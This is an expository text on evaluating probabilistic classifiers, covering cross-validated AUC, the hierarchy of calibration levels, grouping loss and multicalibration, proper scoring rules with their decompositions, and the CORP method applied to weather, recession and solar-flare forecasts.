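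Cross-validation produces predictions from several models, so one can either calculate an AUC within each fold and average the results, or pool all the predictions and calculate a single AUC. Averaging compares only cases scored by the same model, but each fold may have few events. With 500 cases, 50 events and ten equal folds, each fold has 5 events and 45 non-events. At an AUC of 0.8, the standard error within a fold is about 0.12, so some folds will look excellent and others barely better than chance. The average is much more stable. If the folds were independent, its standard error would be 0.039, the same as for a single test set of 500, even though it uses only a tenth of the pairs of events and non-events.

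Pooling uses all the pairs, including those in which different models scored the two cases, so the pooled AUC can be badly wrong if the models' scores are on slightly different scales. As an extreme example, suppose a "classifier" ignores its inputs and predicts the base rate of its training data, and it is tested on the ten cases by leaving out one at a time. The prediction is 4/9, or 0.44, when the left-out case is an event, and 5/9, or 0.56, when it is a non-event. Every event therefore has a lower prediction than every non-event, and the pooled AUC is 0, although a classifier that ignores its inputs should have an AUC of 0.5. The distortion is usually far smaller with ten large folds and a reasonable model, but averaging within folds avoids it as long as every fold contains both events and non-events.

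## Calibration: matching predictions to frequencies

Halving every prediction leaves the AUC unchanged, so someone who wants to know whether 0.2 really means 0.2 needs a different check. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of *p*, the share of events is *p*:

P(*Y* = 1 | prediction = *p*) = *p*, for every value *p* that the classifier outputs.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) restates the definition of calibration by comparing the real world with a simulated one. The simulated world keeps the classifier's predictions but replaces each real outcome with the toss of a coin that comes up "event" with the predicted probability. If the classifier is calibrated, nobody who sees only the predictions and outcomes can tell the two worlds apart, though someone who also sees the inputs might be able to.

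Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, because each groups that day with a different set of days. A calibrated forecast is still safe to act on. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting wet has a loss of 0.9. A person who knows only the forecast minimizes their expected loss by carrying an umbrella when the forecast is above 10%, even if it differs from the true probability.

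In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguished four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. The definition above is of moderate calibration.

### Mean calibration

Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the base rate. The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events divided by the sum of the predictions. The ten cases include five events and their predictions add up to 5.4, so the ratio is 0.93. A ratio above 1 means the predictions are too low on average.

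The calibration intercept measures the same thing on the scale of log-odds, where a probability *p* becomes log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is the constant *a* in the model

log-odds of the event = *a* + log-odds of the prediction,

which an analyst fits by logistic regression. A positive intercept means that the predictions are too low. For the ten cases it is −0.27, so lowering the log-odds of every prediction by 0.27 would make the predictions add up to exactly 5.

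Mean calibration often fails when a model moves to a new place or period. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer. Treatment also changes over time. For example, European clinics now transfer fewer embryos per IVF cycle and freeze more, which can change the calibration of a model that predicts live births.

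A classifier can pass this test by matching the base rate on average, even if its individual probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and a classifier gives 0.7 to the first group and 0.3 to the second. Its average prediction matches the base rate of 0.5, although it has swapped the two groups' probabilities. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, note that correcting the intercept can enforce this balance without making the individual probabilities any more believable.

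### Weak calibration

Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread. The calibration slope is the coefficient *b* in

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the prediction.

A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too cautious. A model is weakly calibrated if its calibration intercept is 0 and its slope is 1. For the ten cases, the slope is 0.61, and the fitted equation changes a prediction of 0.9 to 0.76 and a prediction of 0.2 to 0.26. The constant *a* in this equation is −0.18. It is easy to confuse with the calibration intercept because both come from a logistic regression on the same data, but the calibration intercept is estimated with the slope held at 1 and is −0.27.

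The usual cause of a low slope is overfitting. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated patients whose risk depended on four inputs and fitted models of the correct form. On 10,000 new patients, a model fitted to 100 patients had a slope of 0.80 and an intercept of −0.28, while one fitted to 10,000 had a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of −0.04. But a model fitted to 10,000 patients and tested on only 100 new ones had a slope of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.27, so a small test set can make a good model look overfitted.

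Even a fairly large test set leaves some uncertainty about the calibration slope. The documentation of CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R, includes a model with four inputs fitted to 1,000 simulated cases and tested on 500 more from the same process. The slope is 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.98. Overfitting should be slight with so few inputs and so many cases, so most of the shortfall from 1 is probably due to chance.

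Van Calster and colleagues describe a model with both problems. It predicted obstructive coronary artery disease, and was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the predictions were too extreme and much too high, even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than in the development data (31%). You therefore can't tell the direction of the error from a difference in base rates alone.

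An ordinary logistic regression has a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 on its own training data because the fitting method forces this, so weak calibration is informative only on held-out data.

### Moderate calibration and the calibration plot

Moderate calibration requires predictions to match frequencies at every level. To let people check this by eye, a calibration plot (or reliability diagram) shows the prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of events on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. Predictions are too low where points lie above the diagonal and too high where they lie below it. The ten cases give three points, at (0.2, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.75). They rise less steeply than the diagonal, which is the typical pattern of overconfidence.

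The intercept and slope describe this plot with a two-parameter curve, so they can miss a bend. In another simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, but the model used the biomarker itself. The intercept and slope were perfect on the development data, while a flexible curve showed clear miscalibration. However, the same researchers recommend at least 200 events and 200 non-events for a flexible curve, compared with at least 100 of each for the intercept and slope.

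They also proved that acting on a moderately calibrated model is never worse on average than treating everyone or treating no one. This is because, among patients with a given prediction, the share who have the event equals the prediction, so comparing the prediction with the threshold leads to the better choice for those patients as a group. The same isn't guaranteed for a weakly calibrated model, because its predictions can be wrong near the threshold.

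### Calibration error

Calibration error summarizes the distance from the diagonal in one number:

calibration error = E |P(*Y* = 1 | prediction) − prediction|.

*V-ECE* (2026) describes calibration error as the average probability mass by which the model is wrong. If we treat the ten cases as a whole population, the gaps between prediction and frequency are 0.05 for the four cases at 0.2, zero for the two at 0.5 and 0.15 for the four at 0.9. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.08. Halving the predictions, or replacing them all with 0.5, gives the following results.

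| | Original | Halved | Constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between prediction and frequency | 0.05, 0, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.93 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.27 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.61 | 1.10 | undefined |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The halved predictions have nearly the right calibration slope, although they are far too low. A report should therefore give the intercept or the observed-to-expected ratio along with the slope.

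DeGroot and Fienberg discussed the constant forecast, which always predicts the base rate and is perfectly calibrated without any knowledge of individual cases. Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecaster who knows every true probability is also perfectly calibrated, so the two have the same calibration error. A developer who aimed only for low calibration error could achieve it by discarding everything the classifier had learned.

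Calibration error also has a betting interpretation, which follows from a result that Gopalan and Hu prove. Suppose a gambler sees the prediction but not the inputs, and can buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, at a price equal to the prediction. The largest average profit per case equals the calibration error. In the ten cases, the gambler buys at 0.2 and sells at 0.9, making 0.08 per case, but can't profit against the constant forecast.

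Many writers use the name expected calibration error, or ECE, for both this quantity and its usual estimate. Few cases in real data share exactly the same prediction, so analysts group predictions into bins. The resulting binned ECE tends to be too high.

### Strong calibration and the two-group case

Strong calibration requires the prediction to be right for every combination of inputs. Suppose a classifier gives 0.5 to everyone in the two equal groups with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Half of all cases are events, so the classifier is moderately calibrated and its calibration error is zero. But it is not strongly calibrated, because every prediction is off by 0.2. If treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 0.4, the classifier recommends it for everyone, including the half who should not have it. A gambler who knows which group each case belongs to makes 0.2 per case on average.

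This assumes that the group is one of the inputs, because true probabilities depend on which inputs are used. If nobody records the group, the same classifier is strongly calibrated.

Strong calibration is almost impossible to check. In simulations by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, four inputs with three values each gave 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one patient, so their observed rate was 0 or 1. The observed rates still did not match the predictions with 10,000 patients for fitting and 10,000 for testing, and did so only with 10 million for each. A continuous input such as age makes a direct check impossible.

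Strong calibration is also hard to achieve. The model would need error-free coefficients, measurements that mean the same thing in every hospital, and exactly the right form, including every interaction between inputs. Van Calster and colleagues therefore call strong calibration utopian and recommend aiming for moderate calibration, partly because trying to build a perfect model encourages overfitting. This is sensible advice for a study with a few hundred patients, but a moderately calibrated model can still make large, systematic errors for identifiable groups of people.

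Calibration error can jump after a tiny change in the predictions. In the two-group case, if the classifier gives 0.499 to the low-risk group and 0.501 to the high-risk group instead of 0.5 to both, the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.199. No user would notice the change, yet it makes the predictions more informative, raising the AUC from 0.5 to 0.7. Gopalan and Hu regard such jumps as a defect and survey alternatives that avoid them, including one related to how far the predictions are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set.

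### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures the gap between moderate and strong calibration. For squared error, it is the average squared difference between each case's true probability and the share of events among all cases with the same prediction. In the two-group example, it is 0.2² = 0.04. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for which a constant prediction of 0.5 has a grouping loss of 0.16.

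Recalibration cannot remove grouping loss, because two cases that both have a prediction of 0.5 must get the same new value. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado conclude that reducing this loss requires a different model that retains more of the information in the inputs.

The loss can be large even in a classifier that looks excellent. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a calibrated model that gives a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer, when everyone in one half of the group could have cancer and only 20% of the other half. They also show that a classifier can be calibrated and have the best possible accuracy even if all its probabilities are wrong, as long as each is on the correct side of the threshold. They found well-regarded texts that overlook this and treat a calibrated probability as the true one.

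Measuring grouping loss seems to require the true probabilities, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a minimum value:

1. Sort the test cases into bins by prediction.
2. In each bin, use half the cases to fit a small decision tree that divides them into regions with different event rates.
3. Calculate the event rate in each region from the other half.
4. Take the variance of these rates within each bin, and subtract the part due to sampling noise and to the width of the bins.

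If the regions differ by more than chance, the true probabilities must differ too. Variation within a region goes unmeasured, so the real loss may be higher.

They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. On a set of 30,000 unusual renderings, such as paintings, tattoos and origami, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss. One of them, ConvNeXt, looked calibrated after recalibration but was strongly overconfident about some kinds of image and underconfident about others. On ordinary photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that assigned topics to questions had grouping loss on five topics absent from its training but no sign of it on five familiar ones. These results suggest that grouping loss is worst on unfamiliar data. But the method gives only a minimum for the loss, so familiar data may also have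 some.

### Calibration within subgroups

A more direct check is to choose subgroups in advance and test calibration in each. In the two-group case, the overall calibration error is 0, but the error within each group is 0.2. Predictions for a small group can be badly calibrated with little effect on the overall error. If the calibration error is 0.2 for 2% of patients and 0 for the rest, the overall error is at most 0.004.

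For this reason, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calculates the binned ECE separately within each of a fixed list of groups and reports the highest value, so that an average doesn't hide large errors in small groups. But the highest of many noisy estimates will look bad even for a well-calibrated classifier, so it needs to be compared with the value that chance alone would produce.

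Calibration within a few broad groups is still a weak guarantee. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that puts little effort into predicting repayment in a disadvantaged community and gives all its members the same low probability. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but the lender refuses everyone in it, including members who would very probably repay.

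Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration in every group from a large collection of groups that can overlap. The collection might contain every sufficiently large group that a combination of four attributes can define. If such a combination identifies the creditworthy members of the community, the lender can no longer give them the community average.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly looks for a group, and a prediction level within it, where predictions are off on average by more than a set tolerance, and then shifts those predictions. If these cases make up a share *m* of the population and their predictions are off by *d* on average, shifting them by *d* reduces the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by *md*². That distance cannot fall below zero, so the process must stop. The two-group case takes two shifts, from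 0.5 to 0.3 and from 0.5 to 0.7.

Unlike many other fairness requirements, multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate. But when the collection of groups is rich, finding a group on which the predictions are miscalibrated can be computationally very hard. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, a well-known learning problem. The guarantee also covers only groups in the collection.

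Calibration in every group can conflict with another idea of fairness, that people with the same outcome should get similar predictions whatever their group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts for ten winter days in two cities. The forecast is 80% every day in city A, where it rains on eight days, and 20% every day in city B, where it rains on two. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but the forecast on dry days was 80% in A and only 20% in B, so A's mayor might complain about lost tourism. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that nobody could have told A's dry days from its wet ones in advance, which is convincing if the forecaster used all the available information. If not, the complaint may point to a group that the forecaster should have examined more closely.

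### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a classifier outputs a probability for each class, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues define three ways to compare these probabilities with the observed frequencies.

Top-class calibration concerns only the probability of the class the classifier rates most likely. When the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.8, it should be correct 80% of the time. This reduces the problem to two classes, right or wrong, but ignores the other probabilities. A classifier that always predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes passes even if their real frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

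Classwise calibration checks each class separately and would catch that mistake. Among all cases where the classifier gives class A a probability of 0.1, 10% should belong to A, and the same should hold for every other class and probability.

Full calibration, also called joint calibration, applies to the whole list of predicted probabilities at once. Among cases with the prediction (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the three classes should occur with those frequencies. This differs subtly from classwise calibration, and an example with just four equally common predictions can show how.

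| Predicted for A, B, C | True frequencies of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The classifier predicts 0.1 for class A in the top two rows, where A's frequencies average 0.1, and 0.3 in the bottom two, where they average 0.3. Its predictions for B match the average frequencies in the same way, and its predictions for C are exact. The classifier is therefore calibrated by both the top-class and the classwise definitions, although its predictions for A and B are wrong in every row.

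Full calibration is the most informative, but measuring it takes many cases for each distinct list of probabilities, and with hundreds of classes few lists recur. Even classwise calibration can require too much data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues had about 50 images per class, so they measured top-class calibration instead, as machine-learning researchers usually do. Top-class calibration is enough for someone who acts only on the chosen class and its probability, but not for a doctor who wants to rule out the second most likely diagnosis.

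### Good ranking with poor probabilities

Calibration can matter more than a small difference in AUC. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, both of which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20% risk, NICE Framingham would therefore select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

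ADNEX erred in the other direction when Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women with ovarian tumours:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.17 to 1.29 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.01 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.05 |

The model ranked patients well but underestimated their risk. Its predictions added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434. Correcting for the intercept of 0.81 multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.2, which turns a prediction of 10% into 20%. The slope was close to 1, so the spread of the predictions was about right. The binned ECE was 0.091, almost the same as the difference between the base rate (0.49) and the average prediction (0.40), so nearly all of the miscalibration was in one direction. The calibration curve was also almost entirely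 above the diagonal.

An error like this is easy to correct. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX with a logistic regression on the same 894 women, which necessarily made the intercept 0 and the slope 1. The binned ECE fell to 0.017, and the AUC did not change. At the 10% threshold, cancers classified as low risk fell from 20 to 7, while benign tumours classified as high risk rose from 164 to 269. Accuracy dropped from 0.79 to 0.69 even though the probabilities had improved, because accuracy weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Net benefit, which weights the two errors by their harm, hardly changed.

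## How one score contains both measures

AUC measures only discrimination, so when one classifier ranks better and another is better calibrated, AUC and calibration error cannot show which predicts better overall. A proper score can, because it measures the quality of the probabilities as a whole. Its average also splits exactly into a part for calibration and a part for discrimination.

### Proper scores

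A score here is a penalty computed from the prediction *x* and the outcome *y*, so lower is better. The two most common are the Brier score, (*x* − *y*)², and log loss, which is −log *x* if the event happens and −log(1 − *x*) if it doesn't. Analysts average the penalty over the test cases.

A score is proper if, for an event with true probability *p*, no prediction has a lower expected penalty than *p*. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected penalty. Under a strictly proper score, forecasters who want the best expected result have to report the probability they believe.

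The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. If the true probability is *p* and the prediction is *x*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on *x*, and (*x* − *p*)² is zero only when *x* = *p*, so *p* is the only best prediction.

Log loss is also strictly proper, but the absolute difference between *x* and *y* is not proper. If the true probability is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.42 for predicting 0.3 and 0.3 for predicting 0, so forecasters would do best by rounding every prediction to 0 or 1. The error rate (1 minus accuracy) is proper but not strictly proper, because any prediction on the correct side of 0.5 does equally well.

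### Murphy's decomposition

Murphy's split of the Brier score follows from the same algebra. Take all the cases with prediction *x* and let *f* be the share of them that are events. Their average Brier score is (*x* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*), which is the formula above with *f* in place of *p*. Averaging over all the cases gives

Brier score = mean of (*x* − *f*)² + mean of *f*(1 − *f*).

The average of *f* over all cases is the base rate π, so the mean of *f*(1 − *f*) equals π(1 − π) minus the variance of *f*. Therefore

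Brier score = mean of (*x* − *f*)² − mean of (*f* − π)² + π(1 − π).

The three terms are miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the calibration plot. Discrimination measures how much the event rate differs between predictions, and it is subtracted because larger differences improve the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and equals the score of someone who predicts the base rate every time.

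For the ten cases:

| Prediction | Share of cases | Share of events | (*x* − *f*)² | (*f* − π)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| Weighted mean | | | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.21, and adding up the ten squared errors directly gives the same result. The decomposition also shows what happens to altered predictions:

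| Predictions | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Halved | 0.0575 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2575 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recalibrated to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Halving the predictions leaves discrimination unchanged, but someone who used the halved probabilities without correcting them would score worse than someone who ignored them and always predicted 0.5.

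Because uncertainty is part of the Brier score, scores from populations with different base rates are not comparable. If 1% of cases are events, predicting 0.01 for everyone scores 0.0099, which looks much better than the 0.21 for the ten cases. Forecasters often report a Brier skill score instead, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty. It is 0.16 for the ten cases, −0.03 for the halved predictions and 0 for always predicting the base rate.

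### The same split for every proper score

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that nothing in this argument is special to squared error. Let *s*(*x*, *p*) be the expected penalty for predicting *x* when the true probability is *p*. Call *e*(*p*) = *s*(*p*, *p*) the entropy, the penalty that remains even for the right prediction, and call *d*(*x*, *p*) = *s*(*x*, *p*) − *e*(*p*) the divergence, the extra penalty for predicting *x* instead. A score is proper exactly when the divergence is never negative. Cases with prediction *x* are events with some probability *f*, so their expected penalty is *d*(*x*, *f*) + *e*(*f*), and averaging over all predictions gives

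expected score = E[*d*(*x*, *f*)] + E[*e*(*f*)].

The two terms are the calibration error and the refinement error. DeGroot and Fienberg found this split for two classes, and Bröcker extended it to any finite number of classes. For the Brier score, the divergence is (*x* − *f*)² and the entropy is *f*(1 − *f*), so the split for the ten cases is 0.21 = 0.01 + 0.20. For log loss with natural logarithms, it is 0.628 = 0.040 + 0.588.

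Each score measures calibration error differently, and none of these values equals the 0.08 calculated earlier from absolute distances. *V-ECE* proves that no single proper score has the absolute distance as its divergence. Its method avoids this limitation by using a different proper score for each prediction.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) interprets the calibration error as the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the loss, and the refinement error as the loss that would remain. Recalibrating the ten cases lowers their Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20, and no function of the predictions alone could lower it further. Proper scores are therefore suitable for ranking recalibration methods.

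Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, for any proper score, refinement error is the sum of grouping loss and the uncertainty that would remain if the classifier reported every true probability. In the two-group case, where every prediction is 0.5, the Brier score of 0.25 is 0.04 grouping loss plus 0.21 remaining uncertainty, which only more informative inputs could reduce.

### What the result establishes

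Bröcker's result justifies treating calibration and discrimination as a pair, because every strictly proper score improves when either one improves and the other stays the same. Bröcker also linked the discrimination term to DeGroot and Fienberg's comparison of forecasters. If adding noise to classifier A's predictions could imitate classifier B's, A's discrimination term is at least as large as B's under every proper score.

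The result does not show which of two miscalibrated classifiers will score better. The better-informed one may score worse if its calibration is poor enough. If neither classifier could imitate the other, different proper scores may rank them differently.

A classifier can have a better score and still be less well calibrated. Suppose half of all cases are events, and two tests are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. A classifier based on either test alone predicts 0.7 or 0.3, is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Averaging the two classifiers' predictions lowers the score to 0.193, but when both tests are positive, the average is still 0.7, while the event rate is 0.84. Averaging therefore raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.08. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that averaging, stacking and boosting can all improve a proper score while making calibration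 worse.

### AUC is not the discrimination term

Like AUC, the discrimination term doesn't change under any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions. But the two measures can rank a pair of classifiers in opposite orders, even when both classifiers are perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all cases are events. A two-value classifier predicts 0.25 for half the cases and 0.75 for the other half. A three-value classifier predicts 0 for 14% of cases, 1 for another 14% and 0.5 for the remaining 72%.

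| | Two-value | Three-value |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.750 | 0.741 |
| Discrimination term (Brier) | 0.0625 | 0.070 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.180 |
| Log loss | 0.562 | 0.499 |

The two-value classifier has the higher AUC, but the three-value classifier has the larger discrimination term and better scores. For a calibrated classifier, the discrimination term is the variance of the predictions, while AUC depends on the average difference between two randomly chosen predictions. The variance squares each prediction's distance from the mean, which gives extra weight to the few cases where the three-value classifier is certain.

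Such reversals require fairly similar classifiers. For a set of solar-flare forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that AUC was strongly associated with the discrimination term but only weakly with the Brier score itself. They suggest the discrimination term as an alternative to AUC because it equals how much the classifier could improve on a constant prediction after recalibration. It also avoids Hand's objection that AUC weights the two kinds of error differently for different classifiers. However, AUC is easier to explain, as the share of correctly ordered pairs, and it does not depend on the base rate.

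### CORP: estimating the three terms

Murphy's formula works well when a classifier gives only a few distinct predictions, but most classifiers give nearly every case a different prediction. For example, six cases might have predictions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Each prediction occurs once, so the share of events at each is 0 or 1. The formula then gives a discrimination term of 0.25, the highest possible, even though the case with the highest prediction had an outcome of 0. Grouping the predictions into bins avoids this, but the terms then depend on the choice of bins and may no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

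In 2020 Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed a method, CORP, that needs no such choice. It assumes only that the event rate does not fall as the prediction rises:

1. Sort the cases by prediction, with equal predictions in one group, and calculate the share of events in each group.
2. Wherever a group has a larger share than the next group up, merge the two and calculate their joint share.
3. Repeat until the shares never fall as the predictions rise. Each case's recalibrated probability is the share in its final group.
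4. Calculate the average score of the original predictions (*S*), of the recalibrated probabilities (*S*_C) and of a constant prediction of the base rate (*S*_R).
5. Miscalibration is *S* − *S*_C, discrimination is *S*_R − *S*_C and uncertainty is *S*_R.

The first three steps are the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, which dates from 1955. In the six cases, the second and third outcomes are out of order (1, then 0), so they merge and both get 0.5. The fifth and sixth merge for the same reason, but their average of 0.5 is below the fourth case's 1, so all three merge and get 0.67. The recalibrated probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67. The average Brier score is 0.280 for the original probabilities, 0.194 for the recalibrated ones and 0.250 for a constant prediction of 0.5. Miscalibration is therefore 0.280 − 0.194 = 0.086, and discrimination is 0.250 − 0.194 = 0.056.

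In the original ten cases, the shares already rise from 0.25 to 0.50 to 0.75, so CORP merges nothing and gives the same terms as Murphy's formula. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that the two methods always give the same terms for the Brier score when the shares never fall.

PAV is a good choice of recalibration because it doesn't favour any particular score. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) proves that, among all recalibrations that keep the predictions in order, PAV's gives the best result on the data for every regular proper score at once. Miscalibration and discrimination therefore can't be negative, because leaving the predictions alone and replacing them all with the base rate are both recalibrations of this kind.

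But PAV uses the same outcomes as the scores, so it fits some of the noise in those outcomes. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated in the population will usually have a miscalibration term above zero in a sample, and the discrimination term also tends to be too high. Merging also creates ties, which can change the AUC. In the six cases, the AUC rises from 0.56 to 0.72. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend drawing ROC curves from the recalibrated values, which removes any dents from the curve. The resulting AUC is not comparable with one from the original predictions.

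On 86 days in the 2016 rainy season, a leading European weather model's rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always predicting the observed frequency of rain. The forecasts did contain useful information. Dimitriadis and colleagues found a discrimination term of 0.044, higher than for two of the three competing methods, but a miscalibration term of 0.066 more than cancelled it.

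The average forecast of US recessions in the Survey of Professional Forecasters gets worse at longer horizons for a different reason. Over 61 quarters, its Brier score was 0.118 one quarter ahead, 0.144 two quarters ahead and 0.177 four quarters ahead, where it was no better than a constant forecast. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' analysis, discrimination fell from 0.104 to 0.075 to 0.018 across these horizons, while miscalibration did not grow. The economists' probabilities for distant quarters contained little information about which quarters would bring a recession, though they were not especially badly scaled.

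### The solar-flare forecasts

*A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II* (Leka, Park and colleagues, 2019) compared operational forecasts, which are issued routinely using only the data available at the time, from space-weather centres and research groups around the world. Every day in 2016 and 2017, the participants gave a probability that the Sun would produce a flare above a certain strength in the next 24 hours. The paper found no single winner, because the ranking depended on the measure and on the strength of flare.

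Dimitriadis and colleagues reanalysed nine forecasts of flares of class C1.0 or stronger, on the 577 days for which all nine were available. Such flares occurred on 30.3% of those days. Four of the forecasts had these results:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.449 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.515 |
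| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | infinite |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 |
| Constant base rate | 0.211 | 0 | 0 | 0.614 |

NOAA's forecasters start from the historical flare rates of similar sunspot groups and adjust them by judgment. Their forecast had the best calibration of the four and by far the best discrimination.

ASSA and MCSTAT have similar Brier scores for opposite reasons. ASSA is almost as well calibrated as NOAA but discriminates poorly, while MCSTAT discriminates about as well as SIDC but has the worst calibration. Perfect recalibration would lower MCSTAT's score to 0.159 and ASSA's only to 0.177, so a centre that could recalibrate its forecasts should prefer MCSTAT. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because PAV fitted the recalibration to the same 577 days. The article describes MCSTAT's and SIDC's errors as overprediction in one passage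 and underprediction in another, so their direction is less clear than their size.

### Why proper scores disagree: Murphy curves

ASSA ranks ahead of MCSTAT on the Brier score but last on log loss. Its log loss is infinite because it gave a probability of zero at least once to something that then happened, and one infinite penalty makes the average infinite however good the other forecasts are. The two scores disagree even more for stronger flares, of class M1.0 and above, where a Japanese forecast that used only probabilities of 0 and 1 had by far the best Brier score among the 17 forecasts but an infinite log loss.

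Log loss is infinite when an event that was given zero probability occurs. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, found this "unacceptable". The argument for log loss is that it is more sensitive to errors about rare events. If an event with a true probability of 1 in 100 gets a prediction of 1 in 1,000, the expected Brier score rises by less than 1% above its minimum, while the expected log loss rises by about 25%. A tenfold error like this matters a great deal to an insurer or a nuclear regulator.

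A Murphy curve shows where such disagreements come from. It plots the average loss from acting on the predictions at each decision threshold θ between 0 and 1. A false alarm has a loss of 2θ and a missed event a loss of 2(1 − θ), which makes θ the right threshold for a calibrated classifier. The curve's height at θ = 0.5 is the error rate, which is 0.3 for the ten cases.

Every proper score is a weighted total of the heights along this curve, so choosing a score means choosing the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it equals the area under the curve. Log loss weights each threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5, and the weights grow without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1.

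MCSTAT's curve is lower than ASSA's for thresholds up to about 0.3, and ASSA's is lower above 0.5. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so ASSA's advantage at the higher thresholds slightly outweighs MCSTAT's at the lower ones. Log loss gives much more weight to thresholds near zero, where MCSTAT does better. MCSTAT is the better choice for someone who would take precautions at a 10% chance of a flare, despite its worse Brier score. NOAA's curve is below ASSA's at every threshold, so NOAA is better than ASSA under every proper score and for every user.

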